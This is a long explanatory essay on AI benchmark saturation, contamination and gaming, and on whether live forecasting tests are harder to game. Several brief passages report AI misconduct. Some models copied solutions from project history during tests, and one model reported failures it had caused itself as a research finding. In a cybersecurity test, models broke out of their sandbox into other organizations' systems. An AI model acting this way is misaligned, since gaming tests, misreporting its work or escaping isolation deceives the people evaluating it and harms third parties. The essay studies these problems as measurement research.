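# Benchmark saturation, benchmark gaming by AI labs, and whether forecasting tests resist it

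## The argument and the terms it uses

An AI benchmark is a fixed procedure of tasks and scoring that researchers and companies use to compare AI models. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and lawmakers have begun to rely on them too. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a 2025 review of about 110 critical studies, point to the EU AI Act, which builds benchmarks into its provisions on high-risk systems and on the most capable general-purpose models. The same review collects complaints about benchmarks from fields as far apart as cybersecurity and philosophy. Two of these complaints have led some researchers to propose a different sort of test, in which a model states the probability of an event that has not happened yet. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

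1. The best models score almost the same on standard benchmarks, so the scores no longer tell them apart.
2. AI companies tune their models to those benchmarks, so a high score may overstate the ability behind it.
3. Nobody can train a model on the answer to a question about the future, because the answer does not exist yet.
4. Therefore a test that collects forecasts before the event and scores them afterwards is harder to game than a standard benchmark.

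### Who makes the argument

The argument goes back to *ForecastBench* (2024), in which Karger, Chen and colleagues introduced a test of the same name that regularly asks AI models new questions about future events. They observed that models saturate key benchmarks soon after release and that test questions may have leaked into training data. Developers also have a financial incentive to exaggerate their models' accuracy, and while some fudging is easy to spot, subtler overfitting is harder to catch. They reasoned that the outcome of a question about the future cannot, "by construction", be in any training data. They added that forecasting was far from saturated, since GPT-4, then a leading model, was much less accurate than the pooled forecasts of human crowds. Newer models could make that last observation out of date, but not the point about training data.

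The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, released an updated version in 2025. The accompanying post, *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, gives three reasons to measure forecasting, one of which is headed "Future-only, hard to game". Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also describes ForecastBench as carrying no risk of training contamination. *Contamination* means the presence of test questions or answers, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) adds a second advantage, which is that a model has to generalize beyond its training data to predict new events.

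Others make stronger claims for forecasting tests. The University of Chicago's *Breaking New Ground in Machine Learning and AI* describes Prophet Arena, a forecasting test from computer scientist Haifeng Xu's lab. It quotes Xu as saying, "Unless you can bend time, you'll never overfit the future," and Boris Power, head of applied research at OpenAI, as calling Prophet Arena the only benchmark that "can't be hacked". FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* aims for a benchmark that is "impossible to saturate".

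These claims differ in strength. The claim that no answer can leak follows almost directly from the event being in the future. "Hard to game" is a broader claim, because a lab can raise its score in ways that don't need leaked answers. "Can't be hacked" rules out all of those ways. A benchmark that nobody can game might still saturate if the best models all became about equally good at it.

Other sources support the premises about standard benchmarks. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 language model benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29, using an index they built from the scores of the top five models. In *Lecture 12* of a course on how developers train language models, Lambert gives the example of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out in the same week of February 2026. The tiny differences between their headline scores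 did not show which one to use. Eriksson and colleagues cite work showing that recipes for scoring high on particular benchmarks circulate widely online. It is harder to determine how much of any given score comes from such tuning, and most of the evidence is indirect.

### Benchmarks and the models that take them

A benchmark has two main parts. The *test set* is a collection of problems, usually each with a reference answer, which AI developers are supposed to keep out of training. The *metric* is the rule that turns a model's outputs into a score. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a typical case. The test set is 500 real problems that users or developers reported in 12 open-source Python projects, and Epoch AI runs 484 of the problems. The model receives the project's code and a description of the problem, investigates, and edits the code. Small automatic checks, called unit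 tests, then run on the edited code, and the score is the share of problems whose checks pass.

A language model cannot open files or run code by itself. It needs a *harness*, or scaffold, which is the surrounding program that supplies prompts, tools, search and repeated attempts. A published score therefore measures the model and harness together. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its harness for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, so the same model may well score higher with the new version.

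Developers train a model in two broad stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large amount of writing, much of it from the web, which produces a base model. In *post-training*, developers train the base model further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material, such as worked examples, human judgements of its answers, and tasks that a program can grade. Test questions can get into the training material at either stage.

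A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date at which its training data is said to end. Karger and colleagues point out that people usually estimate it from the time range of the pretraining data, that this estimate may be wrong, and that post-training can add knowledge of later events.

### Forecasting questions

A *forecasting question* asks for the probability of a stated event by a stated date. One example from ForecastBench is whether the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would report 10,000 or more cases of H5 bird flu in the United States before January 1, 2026. *Resolution* is the official settling of the question as yes, no or a value. FutureSearch reports that Metaculus, a well-curated forecasting site, annuls roughly 8% of its questions instead of resolving them, because of ambiguity or other problems.

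Test designers take many of their questions from *prediction markets*, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event occurs. If a contract pays one dollar and trades at 30 cents, the price works as a crowd forecast of about 30%. Designers also use these forecasts as a standard of comparison. The highest human standard is the *superforecaster*, a person with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments.

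The claim that no answer exists yet holds only for a *live* forecasting test, which collects probabilities before the outcome. In a *backtest*, researchers ask about past events and try to restrict the model to what people knew beforehand. Karger and colleagues give the example of asking whether anyone would detonate a nuclear weapon in 2023, which tests foresight only if the model's knowledge stops before the end of that year. Researchers still use backtests because live tests make them wait. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes live benchmarks as realistic but slow, and replays of past events as fast but vulnerable to answers leaking in from the present-day web. Much of the published evidence on AI forecasting comes from backtests, so the claim that no answer exists yet does not apply to it.

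### What counts as gaming

Behind the worry about tuning lies Goodhart's law, which Eriksson and colleagues quote in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording of 1997: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In AI the target is the benchmark score, and *gaming* is any step, deliberate or not, that raises the score by more than it raises the ability the test stands for. As a quantity, gaming is the rise in the benchmark score minus the rise on fresh, equivalent tasks. Suppose a lab releases a new version of a model:

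- Score on the benchmark: 60 before, 75 after, a rise of 15 points.
- Score on fresh, equivalent tasks: 60 before, 66 after, a rise of 6 points.

Gaming accounts for 9 points of the gain and real improvement for the other 6, so a better model can still have a gamed score.

The arithmetic is simple, but finding truly equivalent tasks takes work. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compares two models on 89 coding tasks and on versions of those tasks with slightly changed requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The paper presents the drops as a sign that both models have overfitted to the familiar tasks. That is plausible, given how small the changes were. However, the drops are close in size, at 15.8 and 13.3 percentage points, and a similar pattern would appear if the changes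 had made the tasks somewhat harder for all models.

Subtracting a model's new score from its old one doesn't measure gaming when the new benchmark is deliberately harder. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) replaced an earlier coding benchmark with larger tasks and stricter grading. Six models that had scored between 47.0% and 54.6% on the old version scored between 23.9% and 45.5% on the new one. One of them, SWE-2, lost 26 points, and those two scores don't show how much of the loss came from gaming. The new version did spread the models' scores out again, without any forecasting. If the main reason for wanting forecasting tests is that scores bunch together, harder tasks are a simpler remedy, at least until they saturate too.

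Gaming and saturation are separate problems. A benchmark is *saturated*, as Akhtar and colleagues use the word, when its top models score near its ceiling and nobody can reliably tell them apart. That can happen because the models have mastered the task, which Akhtar and colleagues count as progress.

Gaming can happen when scores are far from the ceiling, and it can even widen the gaps between models' scores. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports averages over 20 benchmarks for four base models. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base led with 85.2 points, about five ahead of the next model. But the researchers found that it could write out many test questions and their answers without being shown them. When they marked every such question wrong, its average fell to 68.6 and it came last. The correction is severe, since the model might have solved some of those questions without recalling the answers.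 Still, a reader who checked only for bunched scores would have had no reason to suspect gaming, because the top two scores were well apart.

### Four routes to an inflated score

*Leaked answers* are the route most people have in mind. The test questions, their answers or the hidden grading rules get into the training data, and the model recalls what it should have worked out. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a task requiring a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave the exact vocal ranges that the hidden checks enforce, although the task description mentions none.

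*Training on the test task* means training a model on material of the same kind and format as a benchmark, but not on the benchmark's actual questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) introduced the term in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They argue that it is not malpractice, because developers have good reasons to prepare a model for the work it will do. However, it distorts comparisons between models. Among 56 base models from 2024 or earlier, those trained after November 2023 beat older ones with equal training compute by 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and by 19 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The lead disappeared after the researchers gave every model the same additional training on such material.

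This route can also make the subtraction above give the wrong answer. The newer models had no lead on two other benchmarks in their usual format, but gained one when the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice. A fresh set of multiple-choice questions would therefore have shown the same rise as MMLU, and the subtraction would have put gaming at zero. To detect practice in the format itself, equivalent tasks have to test the same ability in a different format.

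A third route, *selection and reporting*, does not change the model. A lab can try several harnesses, settings or numbers of attempts and publish the best result, or show only the benchmarks on which its model does well. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, complains that labs publish coding scores with very little information about harness, prompts, tools or sampling, so two scores may well not be comparable. Poor documentation makes it easier to inflate scores, but it does not prove that labs do so. Epoch AI reran GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, on several top models and found no significant difference from the scores the labs had reported. For GPT-5, the lab reported 85.7 and Epoch AI measured 84.5, with a standard error of 2.2. This agreement is less reassuring about coding tests, because their scores depend heavily on the harness and GPQA needs little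 of one.

Finally, there are *flaws in the scoring*, where the metric or the test material gives credit for something other than the ability being tested. Eriksson and colleagues retell the case of a medical model that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-ray images with high accuracy, but had learned to spot the chest drain that doctors insert to treat the condition. In tests of AI agents, *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a finding by Zhu and colleagues that flaws in task setup or scoring can distort measured performance by up to 100% in relative terms.

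A live forecasting test prevents leaked answers because the answers don't exist yet, but it doesn't directly prevent other ways of inflating a score. A lab can train on thousands of old forecasting questions, enter several systems and advertise the best, or benefit from a scoring rule that rewards the wrong thing. Bastani and colleagues report that several models simply copied the current market forecast when it was given with the question. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that such copying earns decent scores but reveals nothing about a model's own forecasting. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) argues more generally that people can game forecasting benchmarks too, and that there is little evidence that success on the current ones carries over to forecasting in general.

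None of this refutes the argument, because its conclusion is only that forecasting tests are harder to game than standard benchmarks. A live forecasting test could leave three of the four routes open and still be harder to game than a benchmark that leaves all four open. Testing the argument therefore requires estimating how much each route adds to scores on standard benchmarks and how much it could add to forecasting scores, and checking whether forecasting opens routes of its own.

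## How saturation is measured and how closely top models cluster

The argument for forecasting tests starts from the premise that the best models score almost the same on standard benchmarks. A gap of two percentage points could be a real difference on a test with 100,000 questions but chance on a test with 50. Akhtar and colleagues proposed a way to decide whether such a gap is meaningful, and their survey of 60 benchmarks is the main evidence for the premise.

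### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when its top models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores are that close but not near the ceiling, they call the benchmark *stagnant*, and a better model could still pull ahead. They do not use human performance as the ceiling because human scores are often missing or inconsistent, and because models can still differ after they pass them.

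To turn the definition into a number, the researchers took the five best scores on each benchmark's public leaderboard. They compared the gap between first and fifth place with its *standard error*, which is roughly how much the gap would vary by chance if the benchmark had used different questions of the same kind. With the scores written as fractions, s₁ for the best and s₅ for the fifth, the calculation has four steps:

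1. Effective number of questions: m = √n, where n is the real number.
2. Standard error of the gap: SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m].
3. Normalized range: R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.
4. Saturation index: exp(−R²).

The index is 1 when the first and fifth models tie exactly, and it falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call 0.7 or more "high" saturation and 0.9 or more "very high". Those thresholds correspond to gaps of about 0.6 and 0.3 standard errors.

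The first step uses the square root of n, where the ordinary formula uses n. The researchers chose the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. With the full n, the largest benchmarks would have tiny standard errors and would almost automatically look unsaturated. The drawback is that the formula treats a test with 1,000 questions as if it had about 32.

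Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth scores 88% on 1,000 questions:

| Number of questions used | Standard error of the gap | R | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| √1,000, or about 32 | 7.9 points | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 1.43 | 0.13 |

The same two scores therefore count as very high saturation in one version and low saturation in the other. The lower index doesn't mean that the benchmark separates the models, because the gap between them is only 1.43 standard errors. The study follows the usual convention of counting a gap as a real difference only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors.

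Akhtar and colleagues work through five real benchmarks. The last column below applies their formula with the full number of questions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth | Published index | Index with full test size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (mixed tasks, regularly updated) | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Math-500 (competition math) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
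| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

The square root makes the index conservative. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, the best model leads the fifth by 11.4 points, but it would need a lead of about 18 points to pass the 1.96 test with the published standard error. If the standard error were calculated from all 2,500 questions, the 11.4-point lead would equal almost nine standard errors.

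The researchers checked how much these choices matter by recalculating the index for all 60 benchmarks. When they used the full test size, the ranking by saturation stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 11 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same one of five bins from "very low" to "very high". When they used the top three models instead of the top five, 48.3% stayed in the same bin. The index is therefore much better for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated. Using the full test size can only lower the index, so it could only reduce the number of highly saturated benchmarks.

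The second condition has a different problem, which is that nobody knows the true ceiling of most benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues used the best score so far instead. This puts the top model at the ceiling by definition, so the index measures only how tightly the scores cluster. LiveBench has the highest index of the five examples, even though its top models score only about 79%. The researchers describe this as stagnation. Because they use this index, their count of highly saturated benchmarks includes some that models are far from mastering.

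### What the survey found

Most of the 60 benchmarks came from the release reports of large developers such as OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Benchmarks from those reports had to appear in at least five of them, so the sample leans towards popular tests. Of the 29 benchmarks with an index of 0.7 or more, 14 had an index of 0.9 or more.

Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, though the trend was not statistically significant. Saturation was high in 42.9% of benchmarks released in the past 24 months and 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. But when the researchers analyzed all the properties together, age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation. The number of citations had no significant link to saturation after they accounted for age.

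The other consistent predictor was test size, with larger tests less saturated. This is partly because the formula gives larger tests a lower index even when their scores are no more spread out. Scores of 90% and 88%, for example, give an index of 0.98 on a test with 100 questions and 0.52 on a test with 100,000. Writing more questions is still good advice if the aim is to detect small differences.

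The survey found no detectable benefit from keeping test questions private, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a substantial benefit. Akhtar and colleagues therefore overstate the result in their conference slides, where they write that private test sets have "no protective effect". Clustering is also the wrong measure of whether secrecy prevents gaming, because a private test can saturate without any leaked answers if every top model has learned the task.

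Most other design choices made little difference either. Multiple-choice tests were about as saturated as tests with free-form answers. Multilingual tests looked less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. However, benchmarks written by experts held up better than others of a similar age.

Akhtar and colleagues suggest that scores converge because developers keep optimizing their models against the same fixed tests. Their data fit that explanation and the alternative, that older tests were easier and models had mastered them, equally well. The researchers compared benchmarks using one snapshot of each leaderboard and had no information about how developers trained the models, so they acknowledge that the study cannot identify causes.

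### How close the top models are now

Sources that don't rely on the index show the same convergence. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* tracks the Arena leaderboard, where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The votes produce chess-style ratings. In March 2026 the best models from four companies were within 22 points of each other: Anthropic at 1,503, xAI at 1,495, Google at 1,494 and OpenAI at 1,481. A year earlier the top four had spanned about 97 points. Under the standard chess rating formula, a 97-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons, and a 22-point lead about 53%.

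These models' Arena ratings may be close because the models have become about equally good, or because voters no longer notice the differences. A score ceiling can't be the cause, since Arena ratings have no maximum. Stanford HAI also reports tight clustering on professional tests in tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and law, where as little as 3 percentage points separated the top 15 models.

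Some tests have gone from very hard to nearly solved within a year. One example is Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult math problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026, while the later Claude Fable 5 reached 88% and GPT-5.5 about 75%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a newer model, reports 98%, along with 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the security test ExploitBench. FrontierMath separated the top models well for a while, but when one model scores 98%, there is almost no room left to show that another is better.

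Tests of longer professional tasks leave more room for improvement. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, corporate law and consulting. Its top five models score 75.5%, 73.5%, 68.6%, 67.8% and 65.8%, each with a margin of error of about 5 points. The margins of the first and fifth models barely touch, so the leaderboard can separate those two, but the margins of neighboring models overlap too much to show which is better.

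Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has no maximum. It set Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150. In October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 166, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which tied for first (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, November 11), which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon roughly matched.

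### Whether tied scores mean equal models

Epoch AI also tests models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, analyzing data and planning research. People grade the results against the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could hand the task to the model.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met that standard. GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Models that nearly tie across many benchmarks can therefore differ greatly on a particular employer's work.

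In the previous round, however, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were close on the index and also tied at 65% on the work tasks (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). That round had only 11 tasks. If the November round was about as small, two or three tasks could account for much of the 17-point gap. The tasks also come from one research organization, so the models might rank differently on another employer's tasks.

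Hong and colleagues offer several reasons why benchmark scores may not match performance on real work. Benchmark designers tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade, and labs sometimes train models for the benchmark. Real work also requires judgment that a short question may not test. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with an output limit so low that 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was studying.

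A second example comes from spreadsheets. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 had the same score on Epoch AI's index in October, but Gemini 4 Argon scores 38.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 23.1% on GDP.xlsx, a test of professional spreadsheet work listed in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*. GPT-6 Astra, which shared first place on the index, scores 22.9%. Spreadsheet work is a narrow skill, so this doesn't make Gemini the better model overall, but someone choosing a model for spreadsheets would learn little from the tie.

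Models with opposite strengths can get similar average scores. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 on the overall index (Epoch AI's October figure for Fable 5.1 was slightly higher). GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the math version of the index but trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on software engineering. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) found a similar pattern in scores published up to March 2026. The top five coding models were within 1.3 points of each other on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, but 9.1 points apart on the science test GPQA Diamond.

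The Remote Labor Index also separates top models. It gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, as the Center for AI Safety explains in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% when the test launched in October 2025. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 16.1% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026.

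In its November launch announcement for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic reported that the model scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. The test has roughly 240 projects, so a 20-point gap is about five standard errors and very unlikely to be chance. But Claude Fable 5.2 was already ahead on Epoch AI's index, where it led Gemini 4 Argon's October score by 8 points and also led GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied on Epoch AI's index and are about level on the Remote Labor Index too. The results therefore don't show that the Remote Labor Index separates models that other benchmarks rate as equal.

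A benchmark can also separate models without settling which one is best. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first despite doing badly at software engineering, but it was well behind Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's work tasks. Both results can be right, because the best model depends on the mix of tasks.

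### Why scores can cluster without gaming

At least four things other than labs tuning their models to a test could cause scores to cluster, although people sometimes take clustering as a sign of such tuning.

Top models can cluster because their scores are close to the maximum. On Math-500, the best model in the survey by Akhtar and colleagues scored 99.2% and the fifth scored 98.2%. The fifth model made 9 mistakes, more than twice the best model's 4. The difference might be real, but a gap of five questions is too small to tell, and the test has no harder questions that could settle it.

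Faulty questions can keep the top possible score below 100%, since a model that solves every problem correctly still loses points where the answer key is wrong. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) looked for questions where models' results didn't fit the rest of the test, such as those that stronger models tended to fail. Experts then reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. In the school math benchmark GSM8K, 42 of the 50 had real flaws. For one question, the grading program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

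In this work, 42 of the 50 most suspicious GSM8K questions were flawed, which Stanford HAI misreads as a 42% error rate for the whole test. An earlier review had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid, or about 9%, and the experts working with Truong and colleagues found 16 more. Even a modest number of errors can matter when scores are close. DeepSeek-R1 moved from third from the bottom to second from the top on GSM8K after an earlier team corrected the test.

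The corrections to FrontierMath raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects posts by Epoch AI. Some of the rapid rise in scores may therefore come from the corrections as well as from better models.

Labs may also build similar models. Truong and colleagues note that many models have similar training data, designs and ways of generating text. If labs train on much the same material and adopt each other's methods, their models can end up with similar abilities and make similar mistakes. Tied scores would then reflect similar ability, at least on the skills the benchmark tests.

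Finally, the models may have mastered the task. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from its work tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, so the task was no longer useful for comparing models. Epoch's staff now partly automate chart-making in their daily work.

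## How test questions and test-like practice enter training

Two of the four causes of inflated scores, leaked answers and training on the test task, occur during a model's training. Auditors can check for leaks in several ways, but none of these methods can rule them out.

### How test questions reach the training data

Most benchmarks are public, and developers gather pretraining data by copying large parts of the web. Blocking a benchmark's own website doesn't keep its questions out of that data, because people repost them in forums, blogs and code archives. Coding benchmarks are especially exposed when their tasks come from open-source projects, since a project's public history contains both the problem and the fix.

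Test material can also enter training through synthetic data, which is training material written by another model. That model may produce reworded copies of test questions if it has learned them or if the developer shows it benchmark questions as examples. *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites work by Matton and colleagues on datasets derived from benchmarks, which can pass on test material even when no string of text matches exactly.

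Test questions may also enter training through user conversations. Testing a closed model usually means sending the questions to the company's servers, and a company that trains on its users' conversations may collect them. This can expose even a private test set. Outsiders cannot see how often such questions end up in training.

A benchmark can be compromised even when none of its questions leak. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) gives the example of a private genomics test that its designers wrote from published case reports. A model trained on those reports may recall which gene caused which disease instead of working it out from the evidence. This is a problem if the test is meant to measure reasoning rather than medical knowledge.

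### How auditors look for leaks

The simplest check is to search the training data for text that also appears in the test. Some developers now also look for similar meaning. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for example, compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and pairs of tasks judged to be essentially the same.

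Text matching misses reworded or translated questions. Angulo and colleagues point to a 2023 experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which a 13-billion-parameter model reached GPT-4's level after training on reworded test questions. Matching also requires access to the training data, which most labs keep private.

Outsiders can still check whether test questions appear in text that a model may have been trained on. Reddy (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, sampled 513 questions from MMLU, the general knowledge test, and flagged 13.8% of them by text matching. The share reached 66.7% in philosophy, but the sample averaged only nine questions for each of the 57 subjects, so that figure may represent only six questions. A match also shows only that a model could have been trained on the question.

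A more direct method is to ask the model to recite the test. If it reproduces a long, distinctive answer that it couldn't have produced otherwise, that answer was almost certainly in its training data. But a model can learn from a question without being able to recite it, and post-training may teach it not to recite text at all.

*Uncovering the Tells* (2026) shows that contamination is much harder to detect in commercial models. Its audit checks a model's replies for signs of memorization. On small open models whose training data is known, it detected 85% to 92% of the contaminated cases at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It was unreliable on Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, partly because it needed plain continuations of text and 93% of the replies were in the voice of a helpful assistant. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, the audit gave benchmarks that the researchers expected to be contaminated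 about the same scores as new ones from 2026.

Partial leaks are also hard to detect for a purely statistical reason. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) treats an audit as an attempt to tell two kinds of question apart, those that the model saw in training and those that it didn't. Suppose a model can complete 10% of unseen questions from memory-like guesses and 30% of seen ones:

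- If the model saw every question, the audit should find a rate of 30%. About 20 questions are enough to detect the difference from 10% four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.
- If it saw one question in ten, the expected rate is only 12%. The same reliability then takes nearly 1,500 questions.

Many benchmarks have fewer than 1,500 questions. Asking each question several times doesn't solve this, because repeated answers to one question are not independent evidence. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* therefore counts them as a single outcome. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) recommends CoDeC, one of the detectors it tested, for comparing models, not certifying them.

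Auditors can also check whether a model's score falls on altered questions, as *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* did, but the altered questions have to be as hard as the originals. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) found that several models often scored higher after another model had deleted, rewritten or disturbed parts of the questions. The paper suggests that fragments of a question can reactivate a memory of it. But rewriting may also have made some questions clearer, so the result is weak evidence of contamination.

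Auditors can compare scores on questions published before and after a model's knowledge cutoff. A sudden drop at the cutoff suggests that the model memorized the earlier answers. This test works only if the newer questions are about as hard as the older ones and the stated cutoff is correct. It also doesn't detect training on similar questions, which would raise scores equally before and after the cutoff.

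### The SWE-bench Verified case

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 coding problems described earlier, is the best-documented case of a leading benchmark becoming unreliable. OpenAI published it in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older benchmark. Engineers had reviewed 1,699 of the original problems, with three people checking each one, and removed those that seemed unfair. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same.

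The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems explained the slow progress. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the 138 problems, was that tests required details missing from the task description. One problem's tests reject any solution without a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description doesn't give. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. For example, one description covers a single bug, but its tests come from a fix that repaired three.

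The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that o3 struggled with. The 82 faulty problems are about 16% of all 500. If no model could solve any of them fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, not far above the record at the time.

Faults like these also make leaked knowledge more useful, because a model trained on the original fix can reproduce details that the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One required a setting called `edit_only` that the description didn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning stated that Django, the software in question, had added this setting around version 4.1.

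To look for leaks more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the problem, the original fix and the tests, along with 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorized. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away, and people reviewed the strongest cases.

All three models could reproduce specific details of some problems or their fixes:

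- Given part of one problem's description, GPT-5.2 produced the exact change that fixed it.
- Given only a problem's ID number, Gemini 3 Flash recited details of the description and the fix, including the new rule for valid usernames.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and function for another fix and quoted the affected lines, including a programmer's comment, word for word.

The Claude example is weaker than the other two, which are hard to explain unless the models had seen the fixes. In the Claude example, the fix deleted the quoted lines, so they were in the project's public code before the fix, and any model attempting the problem would receive them.

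OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had been trained on. In its announcement, OpenAI showed that leaks happened but didn't report how many of the 500 problems each model could recite, or how many points the leaks added. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "flawed".

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because its own probe had found fewer and milder leaks there. It retracted the recommendation less than five months later, on July 8, 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were broken too. An automated review supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks out of 731, and human engineers found 249.

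The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had meanwhile climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Roughly a quarter of the benchmark's tasks had faults that should make them harder to pass, not counting broken tasks whose tests are too lenient. A model that scores 80.3% must have passed some of these harder tasks. It may have guessed well or known the original fix.

The model may also have looked up the fix. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history. Angulo and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of contamination, in which the model acquires the answer during the test. Clean training data doesn't prevent it, so the tester has to remove the answers from the test environment, block web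 access and read the logs. Isolation can still fail, as it did in July 2026, when models taking a cybersecurity test with relaxed safety settings broke out of their test environment and into other organizations' systems. Accounts differ on whether they reached an answer key.

### Reworded copies in an open training set

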